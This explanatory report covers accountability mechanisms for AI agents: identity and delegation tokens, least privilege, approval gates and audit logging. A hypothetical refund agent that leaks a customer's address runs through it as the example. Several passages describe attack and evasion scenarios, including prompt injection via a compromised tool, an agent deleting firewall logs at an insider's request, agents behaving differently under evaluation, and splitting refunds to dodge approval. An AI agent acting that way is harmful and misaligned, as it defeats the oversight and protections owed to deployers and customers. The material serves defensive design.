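# Accountability mechanisms for deployed AI agents and their phased introduction

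## What does accountability for an AI agent's actions mean?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. It can look up records, move money and send messages, whereas a chatbot only writes text for a person to read. Each request an agent makes to another system, such as a database query or a payment, is a tool call. Accountability for an agent's actions means that people can establish afterwards what the agent did, whether the rules allowed it and who has to answer for it. Organisations rely on four mechanisms for this: permissions, logging, audit and assigned responsibility.

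Agents of this kind are already on sale. *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025), an announcement from Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, described a voice agent that looks up a caller's order and processes a refund. In *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, Wheatley (2026) reported that the company's agents can verify an order, confirm that the wrong item arrived, generate a return address and issue the refund. They pass the case to a person only if the refund exceeds a limit the company has approved in advance, or if the case needs human judgment. AWS says the product recognises why someone is calling with above 90% accuracy. Misreading a caller's purpose does not necessarily lead to a wrong refund, but at the volume of a call centre even a small error rate regularly produces cases that somebody has to explain.

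### The parties and the refund agent

Several parties are usually involved in building, running and using one agent. The model developer trains the language model. The platform provider supplies the agent platform, which is the product or framework that other companies use to build, run and manage agents. Tool providers run the outside systems that the agent calls, such as a payment service. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use, and the user is the person who gives it instructions. These roles can overlap. For example, a large cloud company may supply the model, the platform and some of the tools.

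Suppose a retailer deploys a refund agent. The agent can read the order database, send emails to customers, and issue refunds of up to $100 on its own. A member of staff must approve larger refunds. The customer who writes in is the user, and the retailer is the deployer.

A customer reports that a $30 lamp arrived broken. The agent refunds $85 and sends a confirmation email that contains a stranger's name, address and order details. The customer forwards the email to the retailer and asks what is going on.

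This could have happened in many ways. The agent may have queried the wrong order number, or the database may have returned the wrong record. Somebody may have hidden instructions for the agent in a message, which security researchers call prompt injection. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points to work showing that, even without an attack, when one agent serves several users from shared stored data, one user's material can resurface while the agent is serving another. Each explanation points to a different repair and often to a different party.

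Whether the refund was allowed also depends on which rules count. The payment system accepted it because $85 is below the $100 limit, so the agent had technical permission. But the retailer presumably has a policy against refunding customers more than they paid. If that policy exists only in a staff handbook, the agent broke it while staying within every limit the systems enforced.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Companies are nonetheless deploying agents that pay out money and handle home addresses. Such an agent fits the advice poorly, even with a $100 ceiling, and the agencies would probably be uneasy about the arrangement.

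### Accountability, auditability and audit

Nian and colleagues start from almost the same incident, in which an agent emails customer data to someone who should not have it, and they distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and a deployer reaches it when an auditor can tell whether the agent followed the rules and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. Auditability means that the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. They divide auditability into five conditions, which cover the actions, their context, the rules, the people and components responsible, and the integrity of the record. An audit is the process of examining the evidence and reaching a finding.

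Other recent definitions mostly agree, with minor differences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. *Right to History* (2026) adds that people must be able to prove to third parties what happened, as well as know it themselves. This matters a good deal to the retailer, because it is an interested party in its own incident and the stranger whose address leaked has no particular reason to take its word.

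Sources disagree over how much explanation accountability requires. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) calls for decisions, actions and escalations to stay both attributable and explainable, and for records of the agent's reasoning. Nian and colleagues ask for less. They focus on actions that a policy covers, such as a tool call, an approval or a handover to another agent, and do not require a record of every internal state of the model. The narrower standard seems sufficient for assigning responsibility in the refund case, where the retailer needs to know which order the agent read, what came back, what it paid and what it sent. The engineers who have to prevent a repeat will want to know why the model settled on the wrong order number, but they may never get a full answer.

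The central claim of *Auditable Agents* is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is close to true by definition, because the paper defines accountability as the ability to reach a finding from the record. In the everyday sense, a retailer can be accountable without any records by apologising, letting the customer keep the $85 and accepting the blame. But without records it can't tell the stranger who else saw their address, or find out whether the same thing happened to other people last week. The claim is persuasive if being accountable means more than being willing to pay, though Nian and colleagues concede that they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

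### What accountability is not

Observability is the concept closest to accountability. Engineers use the term to mean technical monitoring, such as traces of each step, response times, error counts and dashboards. In the refund case, both tool calls succeeded. The payment went through and the email left the server, so a dashboard that tracks errors would have shown no problem. Nian and colleagues argue that a dashboard can record every prompt and tool name and still omit who made the request, who approved it and what kind of data was involved. Better dashboards could record some of this, and the same data can serve both observability and accountability. But an engineer uses the records to check whether the system is running, while an auditor has to decide from them whether it broke a rule.

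Safety testing before deployment lowers the odds of a bad refund, but it cannot show what the agent did on a particular day. It is also a weaker guide for agents than for most software, because deployers connect tools, write instructions and add data after the tests. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to monitor agents in use, and notes that two agents built on the same underlying system can have different tools and behave differently. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

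Alignment is the effort to make a model pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Nian and colleagues argue that even a well-aligned model needs accountability mechanisms, because many failures start outside the model, as when a tool changes its behaviour, an outside service updates, or a person approves the wrong thing. If the order database returned the stranger's record under the customer's order number, a perfectly aligned model would have worked from the wrong record and sent the same email.

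### Why ordinary software controls fall short

If the retailer had used a conventional refund program, most of this would be routine. A programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance, so an investigator can read the code, enter the same order number and usually reproduce the mistake.

AWS now offers a way to keep some of that predictability. 최 (2026) reported in *AWS, 기업 AI 에이전트에 업무 절차 연결 지원*, for the Korean news site iNews24, that an agent can start a refund and supply the order number and the reason. The company's existing workflow then runs the eligibility check, the manager's approval and the payment in a fixed order, and the agent cannot skip or rearrange these steps. This is an improvement, and a retailer that can work this way probably should. But the agent still chooses the input, so if it supplies the stranger's order number, the workflow may process that order as normal. The agent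 also still composes the email, because the fixed sequence covers only the refund.

Controls that check one request at a time can also miss harm that comes from a sequence of steps the agent picks itself. Here, the agent was permitted to read an order and to send an email, so each request passed its check, but doing one after the other with the wrong person's data caused harm.

Reproducing the incident may not work either. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that identical prompts can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in the other text it is given, and changes in its surroundings. If the retailer submits the customer's complaint again and the agent refunds exactly $30, that does not show that the first run went the same way. A conventional program's code is good evidence of what it did, even without a log, but a record made at the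 time may be the only evidence of what an agent did.

An agent may also create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. The refund agent might hand the email to a sub-agent and pass along more of the order database than the sub-agent needed. The same guidance notes that operators cannot always see these handovers. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent, and that stopping an agent might mean finding and stopping its sub-agents too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for identifiers that distinguish individual running copies of an agent, because two copies of the same agent otherwise look identical in the log.

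Ordinary controls still have some use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, using familiar principles such as giving each system only the access it needs. But those controls depend on somebody already knowing what steps the system will take.

### Where the idea came from

Much of the current vocabulary comes from a 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, published when agents still struggled with simple tasks. They used "visibility" to mean information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how, and examined three ways to get it.

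Agent identifiers show other parties that an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. On a request to a payment service, the identifier could be as simple as an extra line of data, and it could link to a description of the agent and the people behind it. Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens, usually automatically, so that someone can intervene. It suits clear rules, such as "no refund larger than the order", and does not require storing data. Activity logs keep certain inputs and outputs so that investigators can trace an incident later.

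Chan and colleagues presented these as options and did not call for immediate adoption. They worried about privacy, with good reason, since a full log of the refund agent's work would contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. They also noted that people can run agents on their own hardware, where no deployer can monitor them.

In January 2026, Singapore's government published guidance for companies that deploy agents. The country's digital ministry described it as the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026).

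### Four mechanisms that depend on each other

Permissions set which actions an agent may take, up to what limits and with whose approval. In the refund case, the $100 ceiling capped the loss. But permissions show only what an agent could do, not what it did. Without a log, the retailer knows that the agent was able to pay out $85 but can't establish which request led it to do so. *Right to History* argues that this is usual, and that researchers and companies have built rules and approval prompts for agents without a way to produce the evidence to go with them. Permissions also become outdated when nobody is responsible for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent whose broad access the organisation reviewed only once, at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool inherits that access and approves payments.

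Logging supplies evidence of what an agent did. A useful log would let the retailer see the order number the agent looked up, the record that came back, the amount it refunded and the text it sent. But a log's usefulness depends on how permissions are set. In the purchasing example, the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, so the entries look legitimate and delay detection. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent with broad write access installs a security patch and also deletes the firewall logs, because a malicious insider's prompt asks it to tidy up as well. And if the refund agent shares a login with the support staff, even an intact log won't show whether a person or the agent issued the refund.

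An audit compares what the agent did with what the rules allowed. Without one, violations recorded in the log can go unnoticed. The refund agent, for example, may have mixed up customers forty times before one of them complained. Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents*, a shorter essay on the 2024 paper, makes the general point that information does not reduce risk unless people have a process for acting on it. Auditing is hard because agent logs are long, repetitive and loosely structured. It also depends on the other mechanisms. The auditor needs a log to examine, written limits to compare the $85 with, and someone responsible for the agent to receive the finding.

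Assigned responsibility means that a named person, the accountable owner, answers within the retailer for this agent. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann's note *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, Singapore's framework emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable. But that does not identify which person must answer, and after an incident each can blame another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends attaching accountability to roles in advance, such as system owners and the people who approve actions, so that it does not depend on finding one decisive culprit later. If one agent plans the refund, another retrieves the order and a third makes the payment, there may be no single culprit because the error can arise from the combination.

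Naming an owner does not settle who is legally liable, and it does little good unless that person can see what the agent did and change what it may do. An owner without both abilities is there mainly to take the blame. Other parties also control some of what the owner needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes agent developers responsible for building the logging, deployers for configuring and protecting it, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents for keeping their records coherent. For the refund agent, either the retailer or its platform provider could run that software, depending on the contract, and the owner should find out which before the agent issues its first refund.

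## How do identity and permissions link an action to whoever authorised it?

When the refund agent pays out $85, the payment service records which account sent the request. How useful that record is as evidence depends on how the agent signed in.

The quickest way to give an agent access is to hand it an employee's username and password. If the agent then refunds a customer $85, the log shows that the employee did it. The log can't show which of them issued the refund, so it can't clear an employee who denies it, and an employee who did issue a bad refund can blame the agent. An agent that runs on an employee's own computer, under that employee's account, creates the same problem. In *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Fisher and Galluzzo warn that handing personal and work credentials to agents has quickly become common.

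Alternatively, the agent can use a service account, which belongs to software rather than a particular person. Suppose the refund agent, a nightly reporting script and an older refund program share one such account. All three sign in with the same API key, a secret string that a program sends with every request. The log shows only that something holding the key paid out $85. At least no employee is unfairly blamed, but the log doesn't identify the agent either. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that a static key doesn't prove who is using it, and that keys are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. The retailer therefore can't be sure that its own software made the payment.

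The agent can also have its own identity and act on behalf of a named person. The log then records that the refund agent made the payment under authority from someone such as the refunds manager. This doesn't prove that the manager knew about the $85 payment or would have agreed to it, and if somebody steals the agent's secret key and uses it, the log wrongly names the agent. But the retailer knows which agent to stop and whose authorisation to examine, and it can cut off the agent's access without locking out an employee.

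*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the usual terms for this difference, impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, a service can't distinguish the agent from the person it acts for, whereas under delegation the agent keeps its own identity and the service can tell that it represents someone else.

### A credential for the refund agent

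OAuth is a widely used standard for giving one service limited access to another without sharing a password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller logs in and agrees, and the calendar service receives a token, a piece of data that the airline accepts as proof of permission.

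OAuth works well when a person is present to consent and access passes in one step from one service to another. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that neither condition holds for agents. Companies that apply OAuth to agents unchanged either let the agent replay the user's own token or issue broad static keys. Both practices produce logs that are weaker evidence of who authorised an action.

South and colleagues propose adding support for agents to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, the login standard that extends it. A person first logs in with an identity provider and registers the agent there. The system then uses three tokens. The ID token used in everyday logins identifies the person. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. A new delegation token refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when. The person signs it cryptographically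 so that a service can detect a forged or altered copy. A payment service that receives these tokens can confirm that it is dealing with an agent and check whom the agent represents and what that person allowed.

For the refund agent, the main fields might look like this. The last column shows a second credential, for a sub-agent that sends the confirmation email.

| Field | Refund agent | Email sub-agent |
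|---|---|---|
| Agent | refund-agent-03 | email-agent-11, acting for refund-agent-03 |
| Person represented | The refunds manager, by staff number | The same manager |
| Permitted actions | Read orders, issue refunds, email customers | Send one email about order 5127 |
| Amount limit | $100 per refund | No payments |
| Expiry | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |

The agent field identifies one running copy of the agent. The person represented is someone at the retailer whose refund approval limit is at least $100. The customer is the user and asks for the refund, but customers have no authority to issue refunds to themselves.

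Ordinary OAuth permissions are fairly coarse labels, such as "refunds", that can't specify the permitted actions and the amount in this much detail. Fisher and Galluzzo mention an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that engineers created to address this problem by allowing more specific grants.

The expiry limits how long a stolen credential stays useful. Nobody will expect the manager to sign a new one every half hour, so a server would probably issue the short-lived tokens under a standing instruction. The log would then prove that the manager set up the arrangement, perhaps months earlier, but would provide little evidence of what the manager knew when the agent acted.

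Even this credential would not have prevented the lamp incident, since $85 is below $100 and the agent may read any order. A tighter design would issue one credential per complaint, with the order number and a $30 limit already filled in. Those values would have to come from the customer's login or the support ticket. If the agent supplied them and picked the wrong order, it would get a valid credential for that order.

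At least one company reports working this way. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the current version of the Singapore guidance, includes a case from Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the expense limits and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a buffer. An isolated hardware environment checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it.

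Terminal 3's agent also never sees salaries or bank details, only reference codes. The refund agent could work similarly. If it passed an order reference to the mail system and the mail system filled in the customer's details, the agent would have no stranger's address to paste into an email, though it could still pass the wrong reference. Terminal 3 is describing its own system, so its account is better evidence that such a system can be built than that it prevents mistakes.

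### How a sub-agent receives less authority

Giving the email sub-agent the refund agent's own token would be simple, but the sub-agent could then issue refunds, and the log would attribute them to the refund agent. OAuth token exchange is an alternative.

The refund agent requests a new token from an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. It submits a subject token, which represents the refunds manager, and an actor token, which identifies the sub-agent. It also states which service the new token is for and what the sub-agent needs to do there. The server checks both tokens, applies the retailer's policy and can return a composite token that contains both identities. The "act" (actor) field can also hold earlier actors, so the token could show the mail system that the manager authorised the refund agent, which then called the sub-agent.

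The standard makes the actor token optional and lets the server issue an impersonation token instead, so a vendor can support token exchange and still produce logs that don't separate the agent from the person. A request that lists several services and several permissions asks for every permission on every service. If the refund agent requests "read" and "write" for the order database and the payment service, it is asking for write access to the order database, which it doesn't need. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

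Cancelling a token also may not cancel the tokens issued in exchange for it. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the retailer revokes the refund agent's token at 10:00, the sub-agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the retailer's system passes the cancellation on. This is a good reason to issue sub-agents tokens that last two minutes rather than two days.

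The standard lets each deployment decide how much narrower the new token must be. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, is stricter. Every step must reduce the permissions, and systems must validate the whole chain. The proposal also recommends time limits and lets an organisation cap the length of a chain.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI systems to outside data and services. In January 2025, South and colleagues considered MCP useful but limited, because it covered communication and optional access controls but not broader identity management. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) reports that MCP now uses OAuth as its primary way to authorise agents' access, following the draft of OAuth 2.1. The refund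 agent therefore has a standard way to obtain a token for an order database that supports MCP. But OAuth alone doesn't guarantee that the token identifies both the agent and the manager, so the retailer still has to configure that.

MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which lets an agent ask a person for more information during a task. Fisher and Galluzzo note that an agent could use it to ask for a password, which would again let the agent impersonate that person. The protocol includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way.

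### Limits that hold while the agent works

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For conventional software, a programmer can list that access in advance. Agents choose their own steps, so nobody can fully predict what access they will need, and Booth and colleagues list how to set least privilege in this situation as an open question. The refund agent is an easy case because its job is narrow. A general office assistant is much harder, and its deployer will probably grant too much access at first or spend a lot of time handling refused access requests.

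How long a permission lasts matters as well as how much it covers. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes just-in-time provisioning, in which a system grants access when a task needs it and removes it when the task ends. In the strictest version, zero standing privilege, an idle agent has no access at all. Someone who broke into the refund agent when no complaints were open would find no permissions to use.

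A thief can still use a short-lived token for the few minutes before it expires. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend methods that tie a token to its rightful holder, so that a thief also needs the holder's private key. *AI Identity* describes keeping the real credentials in a vault and giving the agent only a reference to them. A stolen reference can't be used elsewhere, and the retailer can cancel it at once. Neither method helps much against an attacker who controls the agent, because the attacker can use the key or reference through it.

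Systems also differ in when they check permission. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent that receives broad access at start-up and then relies on that stored decision. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, uses the agent to reach sensitive account functions, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies want a central service to decide on each request separately. A check at 10:01 can then take into account that the refunds manager left the company at 10:00, which a decision stored at 9:00 would miss.

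The delay from checking every call seems manageable. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that intercepts each tool call and compares it with written rules before it can run. It refuses any call that no rule permits, and it also refuses calls when the checking software fails. Each decision took under 10 milliseconds in preliminary measurements on one machine. The prototype records which rule it applied and which version of the policy was in force, which is what an auditor would want to know about the $85. However, it only simulates credential checks, so it doesn't yet show that the complete arrangement works.

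IMDA recommends enforcing an agent's limits in its tools, so that a forbidden call fails whatever the model outputs. For the refund agent, the payment service would look up the price of the lamp, compare it with $85 and refuse. If the retailer instead wrote "never refund more than the customer paid" in the agent's instructions, the model would usually comply, but it might misread the instruction, or a hidden message in a customer's email might override it. Joshi and colleagues cite A2AS, a security framework that places rules in the text the model reads. Its designers acknowledge that variations in the model's reasoning can lead to partial compliance. South and colleagues likewise conclude that natural-language limits are too unreliable to use alone.

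Ordinary language is still useful because most managers can't write access rules in code. South and colleagues suggest that a manager describes the limits in a sentence, a language model translates them into formal rules, and the manager reviews the result before it takes effect. They leave open how reliable the translation is. A manager who can't write the rules may also miss errors in them, so the retailer should probably also test the rules with a few sample refunds.

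Software can't enforce some limits. It can compare two amounts, but it can't verify that a lamp arrived broken. A limit of $100 per refund also doesn't prevent forty refunds of $90, so the daily total needs a separate limit.

### Binding an approval to one action

Refunds above $100 must wait at an approval gate until a member of staff approves them. Suppose the agent proposes to refund $140 for a coffee machine. It writes a short summary, an employee clicks "approve", and the system marks the agent as cleared to issue a refund. If the gate does nothing more, the agent can then request a $410 refund, or send the $140 to another customer, and the log will show an approved refund even though the employee approved a different payment.

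A better gate sits outside the agent and holds the actual request, including the order number, the amount and the destination of the money. It shows the employee those values directly, because the agent's summary could be wrong. When the employee approves, the gate records the employee's identity, the time and a hash of the request. A hash is a short value computed from data, and in practice it changes if the data changes. The payment service recomputes the hash before it pays and refuses if the two don't match. Each approval should also expire quickly and work only once. Otherwise the agent could submit the approved request twice and pay out $280.

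The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend much of what this needs, including cryptographic signatures on authorised commands. They also want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions require approval. If the retailer's approval threshold applies only to single payments, the agent can avoid it by splitting a $140 refund into two of $70, so the threshold should apply to the total per order. IMDA adds that systems should refuse the action by default when the approver can't be reached.

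Existing products don't always bind approvals this tightly. Another case in IMDA's framework is Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, which asks for approval before it runs commands on a computer. A developer may permanently approve a type of command for a project, such as one that downloads documentation. If a later command downloads the same page but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for fresh approval, but only if the monitoring software recognises the command as suspicious. This compromise is understandable because a coding agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon. A refund has only a few values, so there is little reason not to match them exactly.

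An exact approval proves which payment the employee accepted, but it doesn't ensure that the employee judged the refund well. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex.

### When a trusted agent serves the wrong person

An agent can have its own identity, a valid credential and a complete log, and still carry out an attacker's instructions. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program that has more authority than the person making a request, and it uses that authority on the person's behalf without detecting that it shouldn't.

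May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gives the example of a purchasing agent. The organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to avoid delays, and other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker who reaches the agent through a minor tool needs only to send it carefully worded requests. The agent then changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could never have approved directly.

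The log entries accurately show that the purchasing agent was signed in correctly and acted within its permissions, but they don't show where the request came from.

A partial remedy is to check the requester's permissions as well as the agent's, and to allow only actions that both are permitted to take. In the agencies' scenario of the patching agent that also deletes firewall logs, the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group. Checking that person's permissions would have blocked the deletion.

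A compromised tool is a harder case. The agent is probably working on a legitimate task for an authorised manager when the tool returns text containing hidden instructions. The model reads everything together, and its next request goes out under the manager's authority, so a check on the manager's permissions passes. A narrow credential limits the damage. If the manager authorised the agent only to reorder printer paper for up to $500, the attacker may still misuse that $500, but the agent can't rewrite a different supplier's contract, however persuasive the instructions are.

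The refund agent is a deputy by design, because it issues refunds to customers who can't issue their own. A rule that allows only what both the agent and the customer may do would block every refund. The retailer would do better to use the manager's authority to limit what the agent can pay and the customer's login to limit which orders it can read. The order database would then not have returned the stranger's record. But the basic token exchange request has places for the person represented and the actor, and no obvious place for a customer whose identity only restricts the data, so the retailer would have to add that condition itself.

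### Singapore's rules for identity and authorisation

IMDA's framework collects many of these ideas into interim practices that organisations "should consider", so they are advice rather than legal requirements.

Each agent should have a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically. The organisation should tie that identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department. It should issue and track all agent identities from one central system so that it can find and remove those it no longer needs. It should also log whether an agent is acting on its own or on someone's behalf. The refund agent, for example, might act on its own when it compiles a weekly report and on behalf of the refunds manager when it pays a customer.

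Permissions should be narrow, last for a limited time or session, and follow least privilege by default, with a defined route for requesting more. They should also generally be non-transferable, which suggests that a sub-agent should get its own credential rather than borrow its parent's. As a rule of thumb, the organisation should record each delegation clearly, and people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, an employee who can approve refunds of up to $50 shouldn't be able to set up an agent with a limit of $100.

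These rules are sensible, and the retailer could follow nearly all of them with existing technology. But they allow an agent's identity to be linked to a department, which seems too loose for an agent that pays out money, because a department can't answer a question about a particular grant. The retailer should link the identity to a named person.

### What remains unsolved

IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems struggle with agents that serve several people with different permissions. Suppose two employees share an assistant, and only one of them may see customers' addresses. If the assistant uses their combined permissions, it may reveal addresses to the wrong person. If it uses only the permissions they share, it becomes much less useful to the colleague who is allowed to see them. Booth and colleagues raise the further question of how a system should judge the sensitivity of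 information an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the result, even if each source was harmless by itself.

The other large gap concerns long delegation chains. *AI Identity* finds no production-ready standard for tracing authority through several agents back to a person so that every service in the chain can verify it. Kurtz and Krawiecka regard each handover as a possible gap in accountability. If the retailer runs all the agents and a single authorisation server, the lack of a standard matters less because the retailer can set its own rules for the chain. The problem is much greater when the refund agent calls a courier's agent, which calls a warehouse's agent, and the companies record delegation differently.

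McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to represent the agent and the person across different kinds of token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the existing standard permits a chain of actors but has no common rules for preserving and checking it, and they define six ways to do so. These differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose, which matters to companies that don't want to reveal their internal systems to a supplier. Both are drafts, so a deployer shouldn't assume that its suppliers support either.

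NIST's work is also at an early stage. Booth and colleagues wrote their paper for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems with commercial products. The paper consists largely of questions, including how to bind a human approval to an agent's identity, and NIST took comments on it from February to April 2026. The project is meant to produce a practical guide to a working example. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for 10 November, reports over 600 formal responses and still refers to a planned demonstration project. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE offers a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI".) Joshi and colleagues also mention a separate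 AI Agent Standards Initiative at NIST, which they take as a sign that standards for agents are still being written.

The NCCoE project will initially cover only enterprise uses in which the organisation can closely control and observe its agents and the systems they access. Booth and colleagues leave public-facing agents to possible later rounds, so the first results may not cover the refund agent, which deals directly with customers. The first round also excludes external agents from untrusted sources, such as a customer's own shopping agent requesting a refund.

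## What must the log record?

A credential shows what an agent was allowed to do. To find out what the refund agent did with it, the retailer needs a log, and someone has to decide what it records before anything goes wrong. Nian and colleagues point out that later analysis cannot recover a detail that was never logged and left no trace elsewhere. Once the customer forwards the stranger's address, it is too late to start recording which order the agent looked up.

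### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the finding an auditor has to reach. A complete finding covers an action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and how well the record is protected against changes. Each part requires something different from the log.

Action recoverability means that an auditor can reconstruct each action that a policy covers. In the lamp case, the entry "10:02, refund agent called order database" would be accurate but almost useless for this purpose, because it omits the order number the agent supplied and the record the database returned.

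Lifecycle coverage means that the log covers the whole run, including failed attempts, retries and approvals. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that reads customer records and then tries to send an email. A policy check blocks the email, a person approves a modified version, and the agent sends that instead. If the log records only the reading of the records and the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or got around it.

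Policy checkability means that the log contains enough information to decide mechanically whether the agent followed a rule. Nian and colleagues limit this to structural policies, which are rules that software can check, such as "this tool needs prior approval". A rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer falls outside their framework, because somebody has to judge what counts as identifying. The leaked address breaks this kind of rule, so the retailer could add a narrower one that software can check, requiring every name and address in an email to come from the recipient's own customer record. The log would then have to show where each name and address came from.

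Responsibility attribution means that an auditor can trace an action back through every agent and tool to the person who started it. If the refund agent hands the email to a sub-agent and the log records only the sub-agent, the auditor can see which agent sent the stranger's address but not which agent supplied it.

Evidence integrity means that nobody can alter the log unnoticed. The other four conditions depend on it, though it concerns how the retailer stores the log more than what the log contains.

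Nian and colleagues argue that each of the five conditions can fail while the others hold, and that other candidates either reduce to these five or, like privacy, limit how a deployer may collect evidence. They do not formally prove that five are enough, and they accept that agents with physical effects might need more. The list seems adequate for agents that handle refunds and emails.

### Measuring what is missing

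Suppose the refund agent paid 1,000 refunds last month, all above $100, so each needed staff approval. The payment service's statement lists all 1,000, but the retailer's log contains only 950. The retailer wants eight fields for each refund, and the log has six of them: the time, the agent, the person it represented, the order number, the amount and the card that received the money. The approval and the payment service's reply are missing.

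It also has five policies for these refunds:

- The refund must not exceed the price paid.
- The money must go back to the card used for the purchase.
- The refund must come within 60 days of the purchase.
- A member of staff must have approved this exact refund.
- That person's approval limit must cover the amount.

An auditor can decide the first three by using the order number to look up the price, the original card and the purchase date. The auditor needs the approval field to decide the last two.

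Nian and colleagues define a measure for each of these gaps.

| Measure | Definition | Result for this log |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Logged policy-relevant actions ÷ all policy-relevant actions | 950 ÷ 1,000 = 95% |
| Record fidelity | Average share of the required fields that the log preserves, counting only logged actions | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% |
| Structural policy decidability rate | Policies that an auditor can decide from the log ÷ all policies | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% |
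| Attribution completeness | Actions with a fully recovered responsibility chain ÷ all policy-relevant actions | 0 ÷ 1,000 = 0% |

The retailer should count the member of staff who approved each refund as part of the chain. The log never names that person, so zero chains are complete, even though the log covers 95% of the refunds.

The 60% figure is too high, because an auditor can apply the three decidable policies only to the 950 logged refunds. Checking every refund against every policy would take 5,000 decisions, and the log contains enough information for 2,850 of them, or 57%. Missing refunds would be a bigger problem for a policy on daily totals, because an auditor can't calculate an accurate total for a day with unlogged refunds.

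To calculate the coverage rate, the retailer also needs the total number of refunds, which it has to get from the payment service or the bank because the log can't supply it. The 50 missing refunds are probably not a random sample. Nian and colleagues note that existing records often leave out error paths, retries and fallbacks, so the unlogged refunds may well be the ones where something unusual happened.

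Lifecycle coverage has two measures. Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of a run's phases that the log records, and gap burden is the total length of the phases it misses. Gap burden is needed because a log that covers nine out of ten phases scores 90% on phase coverage whether the missing phase lasted one step or a thousand. If an auditor finds no approval phase, neither measure shows whether the approval never happened or the software failed to record it. Markers at the start and end of each phase may resolve this, though Nian and colleagues still treat it as an open problem.

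A second measure of the chain is the average length that an auditor can recover. The count starts with the agent that acted, works back link by link, and stops at the first gap. Suppose an email should be traceable from the email sub-agent through the refund agent to the refunds manager. If the log names the sub-agent and the manager but not the refund agent, the recovered length is one. Stopping at the gap is sensible because, without the middle link, the auditor could only guess that the manager's authority reached the sub-agent by the proper route.

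A deployer sets a minimum for most of these measures, and the log passes if it meets them all. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the minimums. For an agent that pays out money, 95% coverage of payments looks too low to me, since the payment service already has the full list.

### How one missing field defeats a policy

Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable from a log if any field needed to decide it is absent from every entry that could bear on the policy. The proof takes only a few lines, since the decision requires that field and the log as a whole lacks it.

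Logging more refunds with the same fields helps little. If the retailer logs the 50 missing refunds with the same six fields, the share of refunds it can decide individually rises from 57% to 60%. If it had instead recorded approvals for the other 950, the share would be 95%, even with the 50 still missing.

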